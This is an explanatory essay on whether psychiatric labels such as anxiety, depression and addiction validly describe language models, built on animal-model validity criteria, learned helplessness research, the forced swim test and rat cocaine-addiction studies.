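# When a behavioral analogy between AI models and human disorders is scientifically valid

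## What is claimed when an AI model is called anxious, depressed or addicted?

Researchers and journalists increasingly use psychiatric terms to describe the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 11 psychological inventories and found that anxiety and neuroticism were the dominant tendencies. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) raised GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire by giving it accounts of traumatic events. Live Science reported that AI models can "suffer 'anxiety' episodes" in *Traumatizing AI models by talking about war or violence*. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a losing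 slot machine and compared their bets with the clinical features of pathological gambling.

Psychiatrists met the same problem earlier, with animals. A rat that has stopped trying to escape electric shocks behaves somewhat like a depressed patient, and a researcher who wants to test drugs on the rat has to know whether the two are similar enough for the results to be informative. In 1984 Paul Willner set out the three criteria now commonly used, which are whether the symptoms look alike (face validity), whether the same treatments work (predictive validity) and whether the same explanation holds (construct validity). Whether these criteria can be applied to a chatbot depends on which of four different claims a person is making by calling it addicted.

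### Four claims in one word

An onlooker might call a chatbot addicted if it played a slot machine with $100, lost a $10 bet, lost a $20 bet and then bet $40.

Someone who calls a model anxious, depressed or addicted may be making only a *descriptive claim* that the model's outputs match a clinically defined behavior pattern, whatever the cause. Lee and colleagues deliberately make only this claim. By "addiction-like" they mean play that fits the clinical markers of pathological gambling, which include losing control over bet size, chasing losses and raising one's own target mid-game. They leave out craving and withdrawal. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) uses a similar measure for emotion, with a ten-point scale. A reply scores 5 to 7 for depression if it contains, for instance, explicit sadness or expressions of hopelessness.

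The evidence for a descriptive claim is a careful record of behavior. The record has to cover many games, because a language model picks its words partly at random. It also has to measure the relevant behavior. For example, bet size alone would miss that a player who keeps betting $10 while their balance falls from $100 to $50 has doubled the share at risk. Finally, the pattern has to survive trivial changes of wording. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, cites a case in which relabeling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that the models had seemed to hold.

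An *attribution claim* is stronger. The onlooker means that the chatbot is in a state that resembles the disorder, and that this state explains the bets. At least some of the evidence must then come from something other than the bets, because "addicted" cannot explain the behavior if it is only a name for raising bets after losses. For example, the same chatbot might take larger risks in a task that doesn't involve gambling, or an experimenter might alter the model's internal activity and find that the bets shrink while its arithmetic stays sound. The onlooker must also rule out more ordinary explanations. Fiction and memoirs about gambling often describe players who double their bets after a loss, and a program trained on such books may be continuing a similar story. Lin states the general condition from the theory of psychological testing that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute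 exists in whatever takes the test and changes in the attribute cause the changes in the score. A chatbot saying "I am anxious", however fluently, does not establish that either part of this condition is met.

A *surrogate claim* is that experiments on the model are evidence about the disorder in humans. Suppose the chatbot stops going bankrupt once the rules fix its stake for the whole session, and a researcher concludes that the same rule would protect casino customers. That conclusion needs evidence from humans, either that such predictions have come true before or that the chatbot's bets and a gambler's probably have the same causes. Magdalena Wekenborg, a biopsychologist at TU Dresden, has made a prominent claim of this kind. EKFZ for Digital Health's *Advancing research on the human mind* describes how she and her colleagues used standard texts to induce seven states, including sadness,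 anxiety and stress, in six language models. They propose using such models to study mental illness and try out therapies. In Nautilus' *Does Your Chatbot Need a Therapist?* (2026), she imagined a future in which the developers of a new therapy would first have to show that it works on language models. She compared the models to a mouse that lacks a gene and shows something like borderline personality disorder. Researchers can use the mouse to study certain aspects of the disorder, even though nobody would say that it "has" the disorder.

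The *transfer claim* is that what clinicians know about a disorder in people predicts how the model will behave, or how to correct it. For example, many gamblers believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely. A developer relies on transfer when reasoning that a chatbot's betting must rest on the same error, and that explaining the odds will therefore reduce the betting. This claim is the easiest to test after the descriptive one, because the test needs no patients and no theory of how the model works internally. The developer can explain the odds to the chatbot and count its bets. This test also needs a comparison, because if one added line telling the chatbot to play safe works just as well, the knowledge about gamblers has contributed nothing.

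Lin argues that the burden of proof grows as researchers move from describing a model's behavior, to simulating people with it, to explaining human cognition through it, and that each step must also meet the requirements of the one before. Transfer falls outside this sequence because its conclusions are about the model.

Published papers often shift from one kind of claim to another within a page. Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" metaphorically, as a label for GPT-4's answers on a questionnaire, which is a descriptive claim. But they also write of fluctuations in GPT-4's "anxiety state", which is attribution, and of "taking Chat-GPT to therapy" with relaxation texts that reduce anxiety in patients, which is transfer. Fedorinina and colleagues define "personality" as a pattern of questionnaire responses and warn readers not to infer human traits from their profiles, but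 the paper's title omits this warning.

### Why criteria made for animals apply

Willner wrote his criteria for surrogate claims, in which researchers study an animal to learn about humans rather than about the animal's own condition. William McKinney, a pioneer of the field, defined animal models as "experimental preparations developed in one species" for the study of another, as van den Berg recounts in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (2022). A critic can therefore object that Willner's criteria don't apply to someone who calls a chatbot addicted but isn't trying to learn about human gamblers.

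The critic is mostly right about descriptive claims, which need only face validity. Lee and colleagues call a chatbot's betting "addiction-like" without claiming that it has the same cause as a gambler's, so showing that the causes differ does not refute them.

With attribution the objection fails, because a surrogate claim of the usual kind contains an attribution claim. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that a rat is a model of depression only because researchers think that something in the rat is at work in depressed patients as well. Anyone who wants to establish construct validity has to show that much. Whoever holds that a chatbot's bets come from a state like addiction has undertaken to show the same thing, whether or not a patient ever benefits from it, and the evidence does not change with the motive for collecting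 it. (There is a weaker surrogate claim that does without any shared state. A language model might predict patients' reactions well just because it has absorbed so much writing about patients, and then only its record of correct predictions counts.)

Transfer claims, which hold that a remedy for a human disorder will also work on an AI model, borrow from predictive validity. To check an animal model, a researcher tests whether animals respond as patients do, both to drugs that help patients and to drugs that don't. This builds trust in the animal model before anyone uses it to try a new drug. A developer with a misbehaving chatbot makes the same kind of observation, but only needs to know whether the remedy works. The observations support slightly different conclusions in the two cases, because a remedy can work on a machine for reasons unrelated to why it works in people. The developer,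 unlike a psychiatrist, may not mind this.

A model that fails these criteria can still be in a real state of some kind. Schulz and Scheuber use the term "machine-native" for a change that imitation of human text does not explain and that no theory of a human process has yet matched. Such a change may matter a good deal to whoever runs the model, but there is not yet enough reason to call it anxiety, depression or addiction.

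### Where a state can sit in a language model

Developers train a chatbot's language model in two stages. First, they train it to predict the next word across a large part of all published text, including psychiatry textbooks, questionnaires and patients' memoirs. At each step, a procedure compares the prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the *weights*, the numbers inside the model that determine its predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet an assistant, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it further on examples of helpful replies and with rewards, which are scores given to the model's own outputs to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This second stage also changes the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use.

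The *context*, the text a model is given to reply to, varies in use. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and, for a chatbot playing a slot machine, the record of its bets and their results. The model uses its weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next word, and the program draws one according to those probabilities.

A model's state can be held in its context or in its weights. An *in-context state* is a change in behavior that disappears when a new conversation begins. GPT-4's raised anxiety scores were an in-context state, because the trauma narrative came before each question in the context and the weights never changed. A *lasting state* survives a new conversation because it is stored in the weights. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a lasting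 state in two openly available models, Llama and Qwen. Further training on examples of maladaptive choices made them more likely to pick the depressive answers on a standard depression inventory, although the training did not explicitly cover that inventory.

The distinction still applies to chatbots that save notes about a user and load them at the start of every conversation. Schulz and Scheuber count such notes as context because the model reads them as text, and deleting the notes removes the state.

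Anyone can delete the story of an ambush from a model's context, which no clinician can do with a real ambush in a patient's past. A researcher who claims that a model's condition persists, or that a treatment durably changed the model, therefore needs evidence of a lasting state. An in-context state may not last even one conversation. In July 2026, Wekenborg told Nautilus that her group was still working out how much further text a chat can contain before the induced mood fades.

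### Syndromes, disorders and induced states

Psychiatrists diagnose mostly by *syndrome*, a group of symptoms that tend to occur together. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* lists nine symptoms of major depression, and a patient must have at least five of them during the same two weeks for a diagnosis. They include low mood, loss of interest, disturbed sleep, fatigue and changes in weight. A language model does not sleep or have a body weight, so even a purely descriptive claim that it is "depressed" can cover only the part of the syndrome that shows in words and choices.

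A person can have a syndrome without having a disorder. Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a *disorder* is a harmful dysfunction, meaning that an internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do and the failure harms the person. Ordinary grief hurts and has much in common with depression, but under this definition it is not a disorder as long as the mechanisms that respond to loss are working as they should.

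Neither half of the definition carries over easily to a machine. Natural selection gave language models no functions. If function means the developers' purpose instead, the clinical label is hard to justify for a model that gives frightened answers after a story about an ambush, because the model is predicting text well, which is the first thing its developers trained it to do. A chatbot that squanders its owner's money does fail at its job, but the harm falls on the owner. Schulz and Scheuber leave open whether anything can harm the machine itself, so they treat an induced state in a machine as at most a model of a human process.

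The diagnostic manuals contain a rule that fits AI models better. Drugs can produce states that look like mental disorders, and clinicians distinguish these from independent disorders partly by whether the symptoms persist after intoxication and withdrawal end. Schulz and Scheuber cite the example of amphetamine. In 1958 the psychiatrist Philip Connell described 42 patients whose amphetamine psychosis was indistinguishable from paranoid schizophrenia. Later experimenters produced the psychosis in volunteers within hours to days by giving them high doses. It cleared within days of the last dose, so by the manuals' rule the volunteers did not have schizophrenia. Solomon Snyder nevertheless argued in 1973 that their state was a model of schizophrenia, because the drugs that relieved one also relieved the other.

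An in-context state is like intoxication in that it lasts as long as its cause is present. It therefore doesn't qualify as an independent disorder, but it could still serve as a model of one. The comparison is imperfect because amphetamine can cause paranoia without describing it, whereas a trauma narrative comes close to telling the model how a frightened person would answer. When a patient's symptoms outlast the drug, this suggests that the illness has another source. The same inference doesn't hold for an AI model, where persistence shows only that the state is in the weights. The depressive versions of Llama and Qwen, for example, kept their pattern because experimenters had put it there.

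These criteria do not settle whether a model feels anything. A machine could meet all of Willner's criteria without feeling anything, or feel something and meet none of them. Animal researchers learned to work without answering the same question. When McKinney and William Bunney argued in 1969 for an animal model of depression, they counted despair among the primary symptoms of the human illness. Yet, as van den Berg explains, they used the word "depression" for what an observer can see, such as social withdrawal and slowed movement. Lee and colleagues likewise place experience, suffering and moral status outside their claim. Ben-Zion and colleagues say it is clear that language models cannot experience emotions in a human way, and Wekenborg does not think they have feelings either. They may well be right, but questionnaire scores cannot establish this.

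## How is an animal model of depression judged?

The earliest criteria were for screening drugs. In 1964 the pharmacologist Paul Janssen listed eight requirements for a good screening procedure, including speed, simplicity and reproducibility, and none of them concerned patients. In 1969 McKinney and Bunney proposed that the animal's symptoms should be analogous to a patient's, and that treatments that relieve depression in people should also reverse the changes in the animal. Later authors often credit their paper with two further criteria, that the cause and the biochemistry be the same in the animal as in people, but Belzung and Lemoine (2011), in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, point out that its list contains neither. Willner, one of those later authors, discarded the two extra criteria because the cause and biochemistry of depression were still matters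 of research and speculation, so nobody could check an animal against them.

### Willner's three criteria

Willner's *predictive validity* was originally about drugs, and it has four conditions. The model must respond to antidepressants of pharmacologically diverse types. It must not miss drugs that work in patients or respond to drugs that don't. Potency in the model must also match potency in the clinic, so that a drug that helps patients at a low dose works in the animal at a relatively low dose. Requiring diverse types guards against a procedure that detects only one kind of chemical action, such as raising serotonin, and overlooks drugs that work in other ways. *The validity of animal models of predisposition to depression* (Willner and Mitchell, 2002) later extended the criterion to all available treatments, including electroconvulsive therapy.

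For *face validity*, the animal should resemble depressed patients in several ways that are specific to depression and occur together in some subgroup of patients. It should show nothing that clinicians don't see in patients. Willner also included the time course of treatment. Antidepressants typically take weeks to help a patient (Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda, 2026, *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*), so an animal that recovers only after repeated doses resembles patients more closely than one that recovers after the first.

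*Construct validity* is the most demanding criterion. Researchers must be able to interpret both the animal's behavior and the matching feature of depression without ambiguity, and the two must be homologous, meaning roughly that they are the same process in two species. The feature must also have an established connection to depression, in the data and in theory. Belzung and Lemoine give the example of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure in things once enjoyed. If anhedonia is central to depression and a fault in the brain's reward system causes it in patients, then the same fault must cause it in the rat.

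Willner's example was the infant monkey separated from its mother. These monkeys first scream and search, then become withdrawn and inactive, much as the psychoanalyst René Spitz had described in human infants separated from their mothers. The symptoms match and the cause is presumably the same. But researchers had not agreed on how the infant syndrome relates to depression in adults, and some doubted that losing a loved one is a major cause of adult depression. A good model of one condition may therefore tell us little about another with a similar name.

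Willner's *The validity of animal models of depression* (1984) applied the criteria to eighteen models. Five could be assessed only for predictive validity, seven for predictive and face validity, and just six had the potential to meet all three criteria. Four came out highest overall:

- intracranial self-stimulation, in which rats work for weak electrical pulses to the brain's reward areas, and a rat that needs stronger pulses than before seems to have lost some capacity for pleasure
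- chronic stress in rats
- learned helplessness in rats
- the separation of young primates from their mothers

Willner rejected two traditional models, reserpine reversal and amphetamine potentiation. Doctors in the 1950s had reported that reserpine caused severe depression in some patients, and experiments on animals showed that it depletes serotonin and related chemical messengers. Researchers therefore gave animals reserpine and looked for drugs that counteracted it, as the antidepressant imipramine did. In amphetamine potentiation, they looked for drugs that strengthened the effects of amphetamine. The reserpine test could mislead because a drug that restores the missing messengers may undo the effects of reserpine whether or not it relieves depression.

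### Learned helplessness, scored

Learned helplessness was discovered by accident. Two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, gave dogs a series of shocks paired with a tone. The dogs later failed to escape shock in a different apparatus, although they only had to jump a small hurdle.

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether lack of control was responsible. They divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. Dogs in the escape group hung in a harness and received 64 shocks, each of which they could stop by pressing a panel with the head. Dogs in the yoked group received matching shocks, each lasting as long as the escape group had taken on average to end it, but their panels did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, every dog had ten chances to escape shock by jumping a barrier. Six of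 the yoked dogs failed at least nine times, compared with one of the unshocked dogs and none of the escape group. Since both shocked groups had received the same amount of shock, the shock alone could not explain the difference between them.

The model does well on predictive validity. According to van den Berg, Willner found that various antidepressants reversed the animals' passivity and that drugs with no effect on depression did not, although researchers had not tested every drug likely to produce a false positive. Nobody could check the potency condition because the drugs in the studies differed too little in strength.

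Face validity is more mixed. Helpless animals move less, give up sooner, respond less to rewards, eat less, sleep badly and avoid company. Only about 22% of mice become helpless, which *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* counts in the model's favor, presumably because most people who live through severe stress don't become depressed either. But helplessness occurs in other psychiatric disorders too, and Willner could not identify a subgroup of depressed patients with this set of symptoms. The passivity also usually fades within two or three days, whereas a diagnosis of depression requires two weeks of symptoms.

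Some of the resemblance between helpless rats and depressed people is not caused by helplessness. After inescapable shock, rats show less preference for sugar water, a standard sign of anhedonia in rodents. But Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, report that rats show the same loss after equal shock that they can stop. Researchers who compared only helpless and unshocked rats would have attributed this symptom to lack of control.

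The case for construct validity rested on a theory about what the animals had learned. An animal controls a shock if the probability that the shock ends when the animal acts, P(end | act), differs from the probability that the shock ends when the animal does not act, P(end | no act). For a yoked dog, the two probabilities are equal. Seligman and Maier proposed that the dog learns this, expects it to remain true and stops trying. The matching theory of depression was that patients are depressed because they believe they are helpless. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) extended the idea to human volunteers, arguing that inescapable events and insoluble problems both teach people to expect that their responses make no difference. The explanations for the animal and the patient therefore agreed, which gave the model about as much construct validity as any model of depression could offer, provided that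 the explanation for the animal was true.

### Two explanations of the same behavior

Another possible explanation is that prolonged shock makes any animal passive, with no learning involved, and that an animal which can stop the shock learns that it has control, which suppresses the passivity. The yoked dogs would then give up because nothing suppressed their passivity. Dogs with a working panel would escape normally because they had learned control, and so would unshocked dogs, because nothing had made them passive. Seligman and Maier obtained exactly these results. Baratta and colleagues say that the original theory was formed without considering this possibility. The unshocked dogs looked like the normal baseline and only the yoked dogs departed from it, so it was natural to ask what the yoked dogs had learned.

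A few behavioral results fit the original theory badly. In *The time course of learned helplessness, inactivity, and nociceptive deficits in rats*, Maier, Coon and colleagues found that the failure to escape disappeared within 48 hours, which is surprisingly soon for a learned expectation, and that inescapable shock also reduced activity that the rats had never had to learn. These results did not refute the theory. Seligman and Maier had already suggested in 1967 that a temporary emotional state caused by learning might explain the time course.

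Brain studies helped researchers tell the explanations apart. Inescapable shock strongly activates the serotonin cells of the dorsal raphe nucleus, in the brainstem, while equal escapable shock does not. When researchers blocked this activity, the rats did not become passive. But the rat's dorsal raphe has only about 30,000 neurons and lacks the sensory and motor inputs needed to detect whether an action stops the shock. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was a better candidate for detecting this, and its signals to the dorsal raphe inhibit the serotonin cells.

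Amat, Baratta and colleagues (2005) used a drug to temporarily silence the medial prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats received tail shocks (*Medial prefrontal cortex determines how stressor controllability affects behavior*). Some rats could stop each shock by turning a wheel, and yoked rats could not. Rats with a silenced cortex learned to turn the wheel as quickly as rats without one, so they had just as much control. They still became helpless, failing to escape in later tests and freezing more than usual, just like rats that had never had control. Silencing the cortex made no difference to the yoked rats, which became helpless with or without the drug, or to unshocked rats.

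If animals become helpless by learning that they have no control, the rats with a working wheel should not have become helpless. The original theory could still explain the result if silencing the cortex kept these rats from detecting their control, so that they wrongly learned they had none. But learning that one has no control also requires comparing what happens with and without an action. If the silenced region makes this comparison, the yoked rats should have had trouble learning that they had no control, but they became helpless anyway. This argument is strong but not conclusive, because another brain region might do that part of the learning. Further experiments also counted against the original theory. When researchers activated the cortex in rats that had no control, the rats later escaped well. Activating the serotonin cells directly with a drug produced the behavioral changes seen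 in helpless rats without any shock.

In NIH's *Rat Brain's Executive Hub Quells Alarm Center if Stress is Controllable* (2005), Maier concluded that "it is control that is the active ingredient". In *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman wrote that their original theory "got it backward". Passivity is the default reaction to prolonged shock, and what an animal learns is that it has control.

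Psychologists learned a great deal about helplessness from decades of behavioral research, including that an early experience of control protects animals later. They could not tell from behavior whether the passivity was learned, because they would expect the same behavior from all three groups under either explanation. Silencing one region of the brain allowed them to distinguish between the two. Behavior alone would also not show whether a language model that stopped trying after a run of unsolvable tasks had learned to be passive, however closely it matched the dogs' behavior.

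*Is Learned Helplessness Learned (2021)* disputes the reversal. It argues that laboratory rats have probably never had enough control over their lives to expect it, so an experiment on them cannot show what happens when an animal loses that expectation. The paper proposes giving animals a long period of control and then taking it away. This might be informative, but existing results don't favor the paper's view. In 1967 Seligman and Maier gave dogs ten trials of escapable shock before a session of inescapable shock, and the earlier trials protected the dogs from helplessness rather than making them prone to it. The paper is more convincing about humans, since a student who fails exam after exam may well learn to expect failure, and experiments on rats don't rule that out.

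The reversal left most of the model's scores intact, since antidepressants still reverse the passivity and the animals still look much as they did in 1984. It did weaken construct validity, because the animal's half of the original match, a learned belief that nothing it does matters, was now in doubt. Researchers can try to build a new match around a failure to detect control, but they need evidence from patients that this is what goes wrong in depression.

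Researchers also need to know which animals the explanation covers. Depression is about twice as common in women as in men, yet most of the work on control used male rats. Baratta and colleagues found that female rats learn to turn the wheel as well as males do, but doing so does not protect them. The females seem to learn the response as a habit, through a different brain circuit. When the team blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, the females shifted to the males' circuit, and control protected them too.

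### Belzung and Lemoine's five criteria

Willner's construct validity includes the events that cause a disorder, the process behind the symptoms and the theory that connects them. Belzung and Lemoine separate these by using five criteria that compare the animal with the patient at different points in the course of a disorder. In their account, an organism starts with certain genes, early experience makes it vulnerable, a later event makes it ill, the illness produces symptoms and treatment reduces them.

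*Homological validity* concerns the choice of species and strain. Willner had no explicit criterion for species. A roundworm may be suitable for studying basic effects of stress on serotonin, but not for studying how depression shrinks the hippocampus, since it doesn't have one. Athéa and Heck (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* that common ancestry makes it plausible from the start that a finding in one species will hold in another, although it doesn't guarantee this. A living animal also contains every relevant factor, including undiscovered ones, whereas the builder of a computational model may leave one out. A language model and a patient have no common ancestry, so nearly all of the support for comparing them has to come from experiments.

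*Pathogenic validity* requires the animal's history to resemble that of a person with depression. Belzung and Lemoine distinguish early experiences that create vulnerability, such as separation from the mother, from events in adulthood that trigger an episode. The events can differ physically as long as they mean the same thing to each organism, as when a cat frightens a rat and a bear frightens a person. Learned helplessness supplies a trigger but no early vulnerability, so researchers could improve the model by using animals with a suitable early history or a stress-sensitive strain.

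An animal model can fail this criterion even when its symptoms resemble those of depression. Removing a rat's olfactory bulbs, the brain structures that process smell, makes it hyperactive and raises its stress hormones. Both changes also occur in depressed people. But people who lose their sense of smell do not report becoming depressed, so the surgery does not reproduce a human cause.

*Mechanistic validity* requires that the same cognitive or biological process produce the symptoms in the animal and in the person. Belzung and Lemoine distinguish this from similarity of symptoms because a process interacts with the rest of the organism, so the same fault may look different in a rat and a person. A researcher has to establish mechanistic validity by examining the process directly, as Amat and colleagues did when they silenced the cortex.

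Their version of *face validity* covers biological markers as well as behavior. Markers correspond if they serve the same function, so corticosterone in a rat can match cortisol in a person even though the two hormones differ chemically.

*Predictive validity* covers causes as well as treatments. If chronic stress causes certain symptoms in people, it should cause the corresponding symptoms in the animal, and if long-term antidepressant treatment relieves those symptoms in people, it should also relieve them in the animal. Researchers can test both predictions without knowing the process that links the stress or the drug to the symptoms, so a model can pass both tests even if that process is quite different in patients.

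### The forced swim test

In the forced swim test, an experimenter puts a rat or mouse in a tank of water it can't escape. The animal swims vigorously at first, then begins to float for longer and longer periods. Becker, Pinhasov and Ornoy (2021), in *Animal Models of Depression*, call this test and a similar one, in which the animal hangs by its tail, the gold standards for measuring despair in rodents. The more time an animal spends immobile, the more depressed its behavior is supposed to be.

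Marc Molendijk and Ronald de Kloet challenged this reading in 2015, arguing that immobility is adaptive. An animal that has searched the tank and found no exit saves energy by floating, and one that floats sooner in a second test may have remembered the first. On this view, the test measures how an animal copes with an inescapable situation, and a rat that keeps swimming is not necessarily healthier than one that stops.

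Supporters of the test can answer that it was designed to choose drugs, and that antidepressants reduce the floating. Belzung and Lemoine give it a high score for its response to treatment but only a moderate one for resemblance, because it reproduces a single symptom. They also classify it as a bioassay, a procedure for measuring something, because it doesn't make a healthy animal ill. Athéa and Heck's general principle that a model is valid only for a particular purpose supports this defense, since a company looking for another drug like imipramine may not need to know what the floating means.

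This defense succeeds, but only for drug screening. If a researcher alters a gene and mice float for longer, it doesn't justify concluding that the gene contributes to depression. That conclusion requires floating to be a sign of despair, or of something else that goes wrong in depressed patients. The drug results don't establish this, because a drug might increase swimming by changing how an animal copes. Observing more floating won't settle the matter either, because we would expect animals to float whether floating reflects despair or a way of coping. A more useful experiment would test whether the animals that float soonest also lose interest in food, company or other rewards after the test.

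### What "construct validity" means

Willner borrowed the term "construct validity" from psychological testing, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had introduced it some thirty years earlier. In testing, it refers to whether a test measures the attribute it is meant to measure. Willner applied it to the relation between an animal and a disorder, and animal researchers still use both meanings. Belzung and Lemoine quote some who define construct validity as accuracy of measurement and others who define it as agreement between a theory about the animal and a theory about the patient.

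These questions can have different answers. If someone proved that floating accurately measures despair in rats, the swim test would have construct validity as a test. Construct validity as a model requires that rats despair for the same reasons as depressed patients, and that would still be an open question.

Even researchers who take construct validity to mean similarity of cause disagree about what counts as evidence for it. Becker and colleagues credit rats whose mothers were stressed in pregnancy with good construct validity, partly because the rats have raised blood corticosterone. Belzung and Lemoine treat raised corticosterone as a biological marker, which puts it under face validity, the model's resemblance to the disorder. Researchers also disagree about which criterion matters most. Mark Geyer and Athina Markou regarded predictive validity as crucial, while Martin Sarter and John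 Bruno put construct validity far above the other two.

A deeper objection is that Willner's construct validity still depends on the unknown cause of depression. He had refused to require that a model share that cause because nobody knew what it was, yet construct validity requires an established theoretical relationship between the model and depression. Jay Weiss and Clinton Kilts complained that models based on theory were no easier to validate than the psychodynamic ideas they had replaced. The best reply is to treat construct validity as conditional. Learned helplessness had it if its theory about dogs and its theory about patients were both correct, and researchers could test each one separately. Belzung and Lemoine's division helps because it requires an author to say which part of the explanation the model and the disorder are supposed to share.

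### Whole syndromes or single components

In 1991 Willner judged that animals could in principle show six of the diagnostic manual's nine symptoms of depression, including loss of interest, disturbed sleep and changes in appetite. The other three were depressed mood, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, and thoughts of death. For a chatbot the pattern is nearly reversed, because it can most readily show the symptoms that patients put into words, such as guilt and thoughts of death.

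Many researchers have since stopped trying to model a whole syndrome, partly because the syndrome is so varied. Eric Nestler and Steven Hyman pointed out that two people can be diagnosed with depression without sharing a symptom. (Each must meet five of nine criteria, so they share at least one, but one person may meet it by sleeping too little and the other by sleeping too much.) Two good animal models of depression might therefore have little in common, and no one could say which symptoms an animal must have. Causes raise a similar problem. Stress and childhood adversity are linked to several disorders, and most people who experience them develop none, so exposing a rat to stress does not make it a model of depression in particular.

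Disappointing results in genetics added to the pressure. Van den Berg describes a 2002 review of 166 reported links between genes and diseases, each studied at least three times. Only six had been consistently replicated. Some psychiatrists hoped that narrower traits would have simpler genetic causes, so they began to look for *endophenotypes*, measurable components on the path between genes and a disorder. In schizophrenia, these include impaired working memory and unusual eye movements. A researcher can measure such a trait in patients, look for its counterpart in an animal and investigate the cause of both. Athéa and Heck similarly argue that, for diseases in general, it is hard to defend the claim that a mouse represents a patient, but much easier to defend the claim that it represents one cellular change or one specific symptom.

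The main objection to modeling symptoms separately is that they may interact. Belzung and Lemoine note that one symptom can be modeled alone only if it is independent of the others. If a patient's poor sleep worsens their mood, and their low mood keeps them from sleeping, a rat with only one of these problems lacks the interaction that sustains the illness. Symptoms are also rarely specific to one disorder. A rat that has lost interest in rewards is a model of anhedonia, but more evidence is needed to call it a model of depression.

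Advocates of modeling components can accept both points because they claim less. McKinney had already written in 1988 that no comprehensive animal model existed for any psychiatric syndrome, and that researchers were studying selected aspects of human illness. Studying components also doesn't prevent anyone from later testing how they interact. But researchers do have to give up the name of the disorder, at least until there is evidence about the rest of it. Learned helplessness loses little by giving up the name. As a model of how control over a stressor changes an animal's response to it, at least in male rats, it has experimental support that it never had as a model of depression.

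## Why is a rat that gambles or takes drugs not yet an addicted rat?

In 1962 the pharmacologist James Weeks described a device that let a rat inject itself with morphine by pressing a lever. Others soon showed that animals would also work for cocaine and most other drugs that people abuse. By 2008 researchers were publishing more than 350 papers a year on drug self-administration (Ahmed, 2010, *Validation crisis in animal models of drug addiction*). The animals took drugs voluntarily and often in growing amounts, so it was natural to regard them as models of addiction.

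A little-known experiment from 1961 should have made researchers more careful about inferring addiction from lever pressing. Robert Clark, Charles Schuster and Joseph Brady kept rhesus monkeys short of water and let them press a lever for an infusion of salt water into a vein. The monkeys learned to press, and stopped once they could drink as much as they liked. Pressing a lever for an injection shows that the injection is worth something to the animal in its present circumstances, but not that the animal is addicted.

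Most people who take drugs are not addicted either. Ahmed cites an estimate that fewer than 10% of American cocaine users become addicted within two years. He also cites a survey of veterans who had used heroin regularly in Vietnam, some of them until they were physically dependent. About 90% stopped when they came home. Vanderschuren and Ahmed (2013), in *Animal studies of addictive behavior*, report growing recognition that studying drug-taking in animals is not the same as studying addiction. *From concepts to treatment* recounts that most of the promising treatments researchers developed in animals did not work in patients, which added to the doubts.

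### Three criteria from the diagnostic manual

Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004), in *Evidence for addiction-like behavior in the rat*, looked for addicted individuals among rats that all took cocaine. They chose three criteria from the diagnostic manual and devised a test for each. To see whether a rat had difficulty stopping, they signaled that no cocaine was available and counted how often the rat tried to get some anyway. To measure its motivation, they kept raising the number of responses required for each infusion until the rat gave up. To see whether it would continue despite harm, they paired the infusions with electric foot shocks and compared its intake with its usual level.

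Oxford University Press' *Animal models of compulsive cocaine use* describes an experiment in which rats had access to cocaine for about three months, much longer than in most experiments. To test how prone each rat was to relapse, the researchers withheld the drug for five days, gave the rat a small dose and measured how hard it then worked for more. They compared the 40% of rats that responded most with the 40% that responded least. Over the three months, the rats most prone to relapse had come to seek cocaine more persistently when none was available and to accept more shocks to get it, while the least prone rats showed neither change.

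About 20% of rats meet all three criteria, according to *Towards a machine-learning assisted diagnosis of psychiatric disorders and their operationalization* (Jadhav, Boury Jamot and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2004 study. These rats have taken no more cocaine than the rats that meet none, so the amount of drug does not explain the difference. They also increase their intake sharply when access is unlimited, although researchers did not select them for that. In this model, impulsive rats were more likely to become compulsive users, whereas rats that reacted strongly to novelty were more likely to start taking cocaine but not to lose control of their use. Later studies confirmed that in people, too, the traits linked to recreational use differ from those linked to addiction.

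Ahmed objects that the scoring guarantees that only a minority of rats will qualify as addicted. A rat passes each criterion by scoring in roughly the top third of its group, so no more than a third could pass all three, even if cocaine had addicted every rat. He is right about this limit, but the share of rats that pass is still informative. If the three measures were unrelated, only about 4% of rats would pass all of them (a third of a third of a third). A figure of 20% therefore suggests that the three behaviors tend to occur together. *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior* reports that five rats in a smaller group of 45, or 11%, passed all three.

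The cut-off is also less arbitrary for shock than for the other two criteria. Jadhav and colleagues explain that when shocks accompany the drug, 60 to 70% of rats cut their intake to less than a third of its usual level, while the rest carry on almost as before, which leaves a natural gap between the two groups. The other two measures show no such gap, and researchers assume that the same cut-off applies. *Neurobehavioral Precursors of Compulsive Cocaine Seeking in Dual Frontostriatal Circuits* avoids choosing a preset share of rats. It sorts them statistically into clusters by their resistance to shock, and 18% fell in the most compulsive cluster.

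Researchers disagree about how much the three criteria overlap. Jadhav and colleagues describe them as complementary measures that overlap only slightly. But *Large-scale characterization of cocaine addiction-like behaviors* reports that escalating intake, resistance to punishment and motivation are so highly correlated that they measure the same thing. If so, passing all three tests is weaker evidence of addiction than passing three independent tests would be.

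### Offering the rat something else

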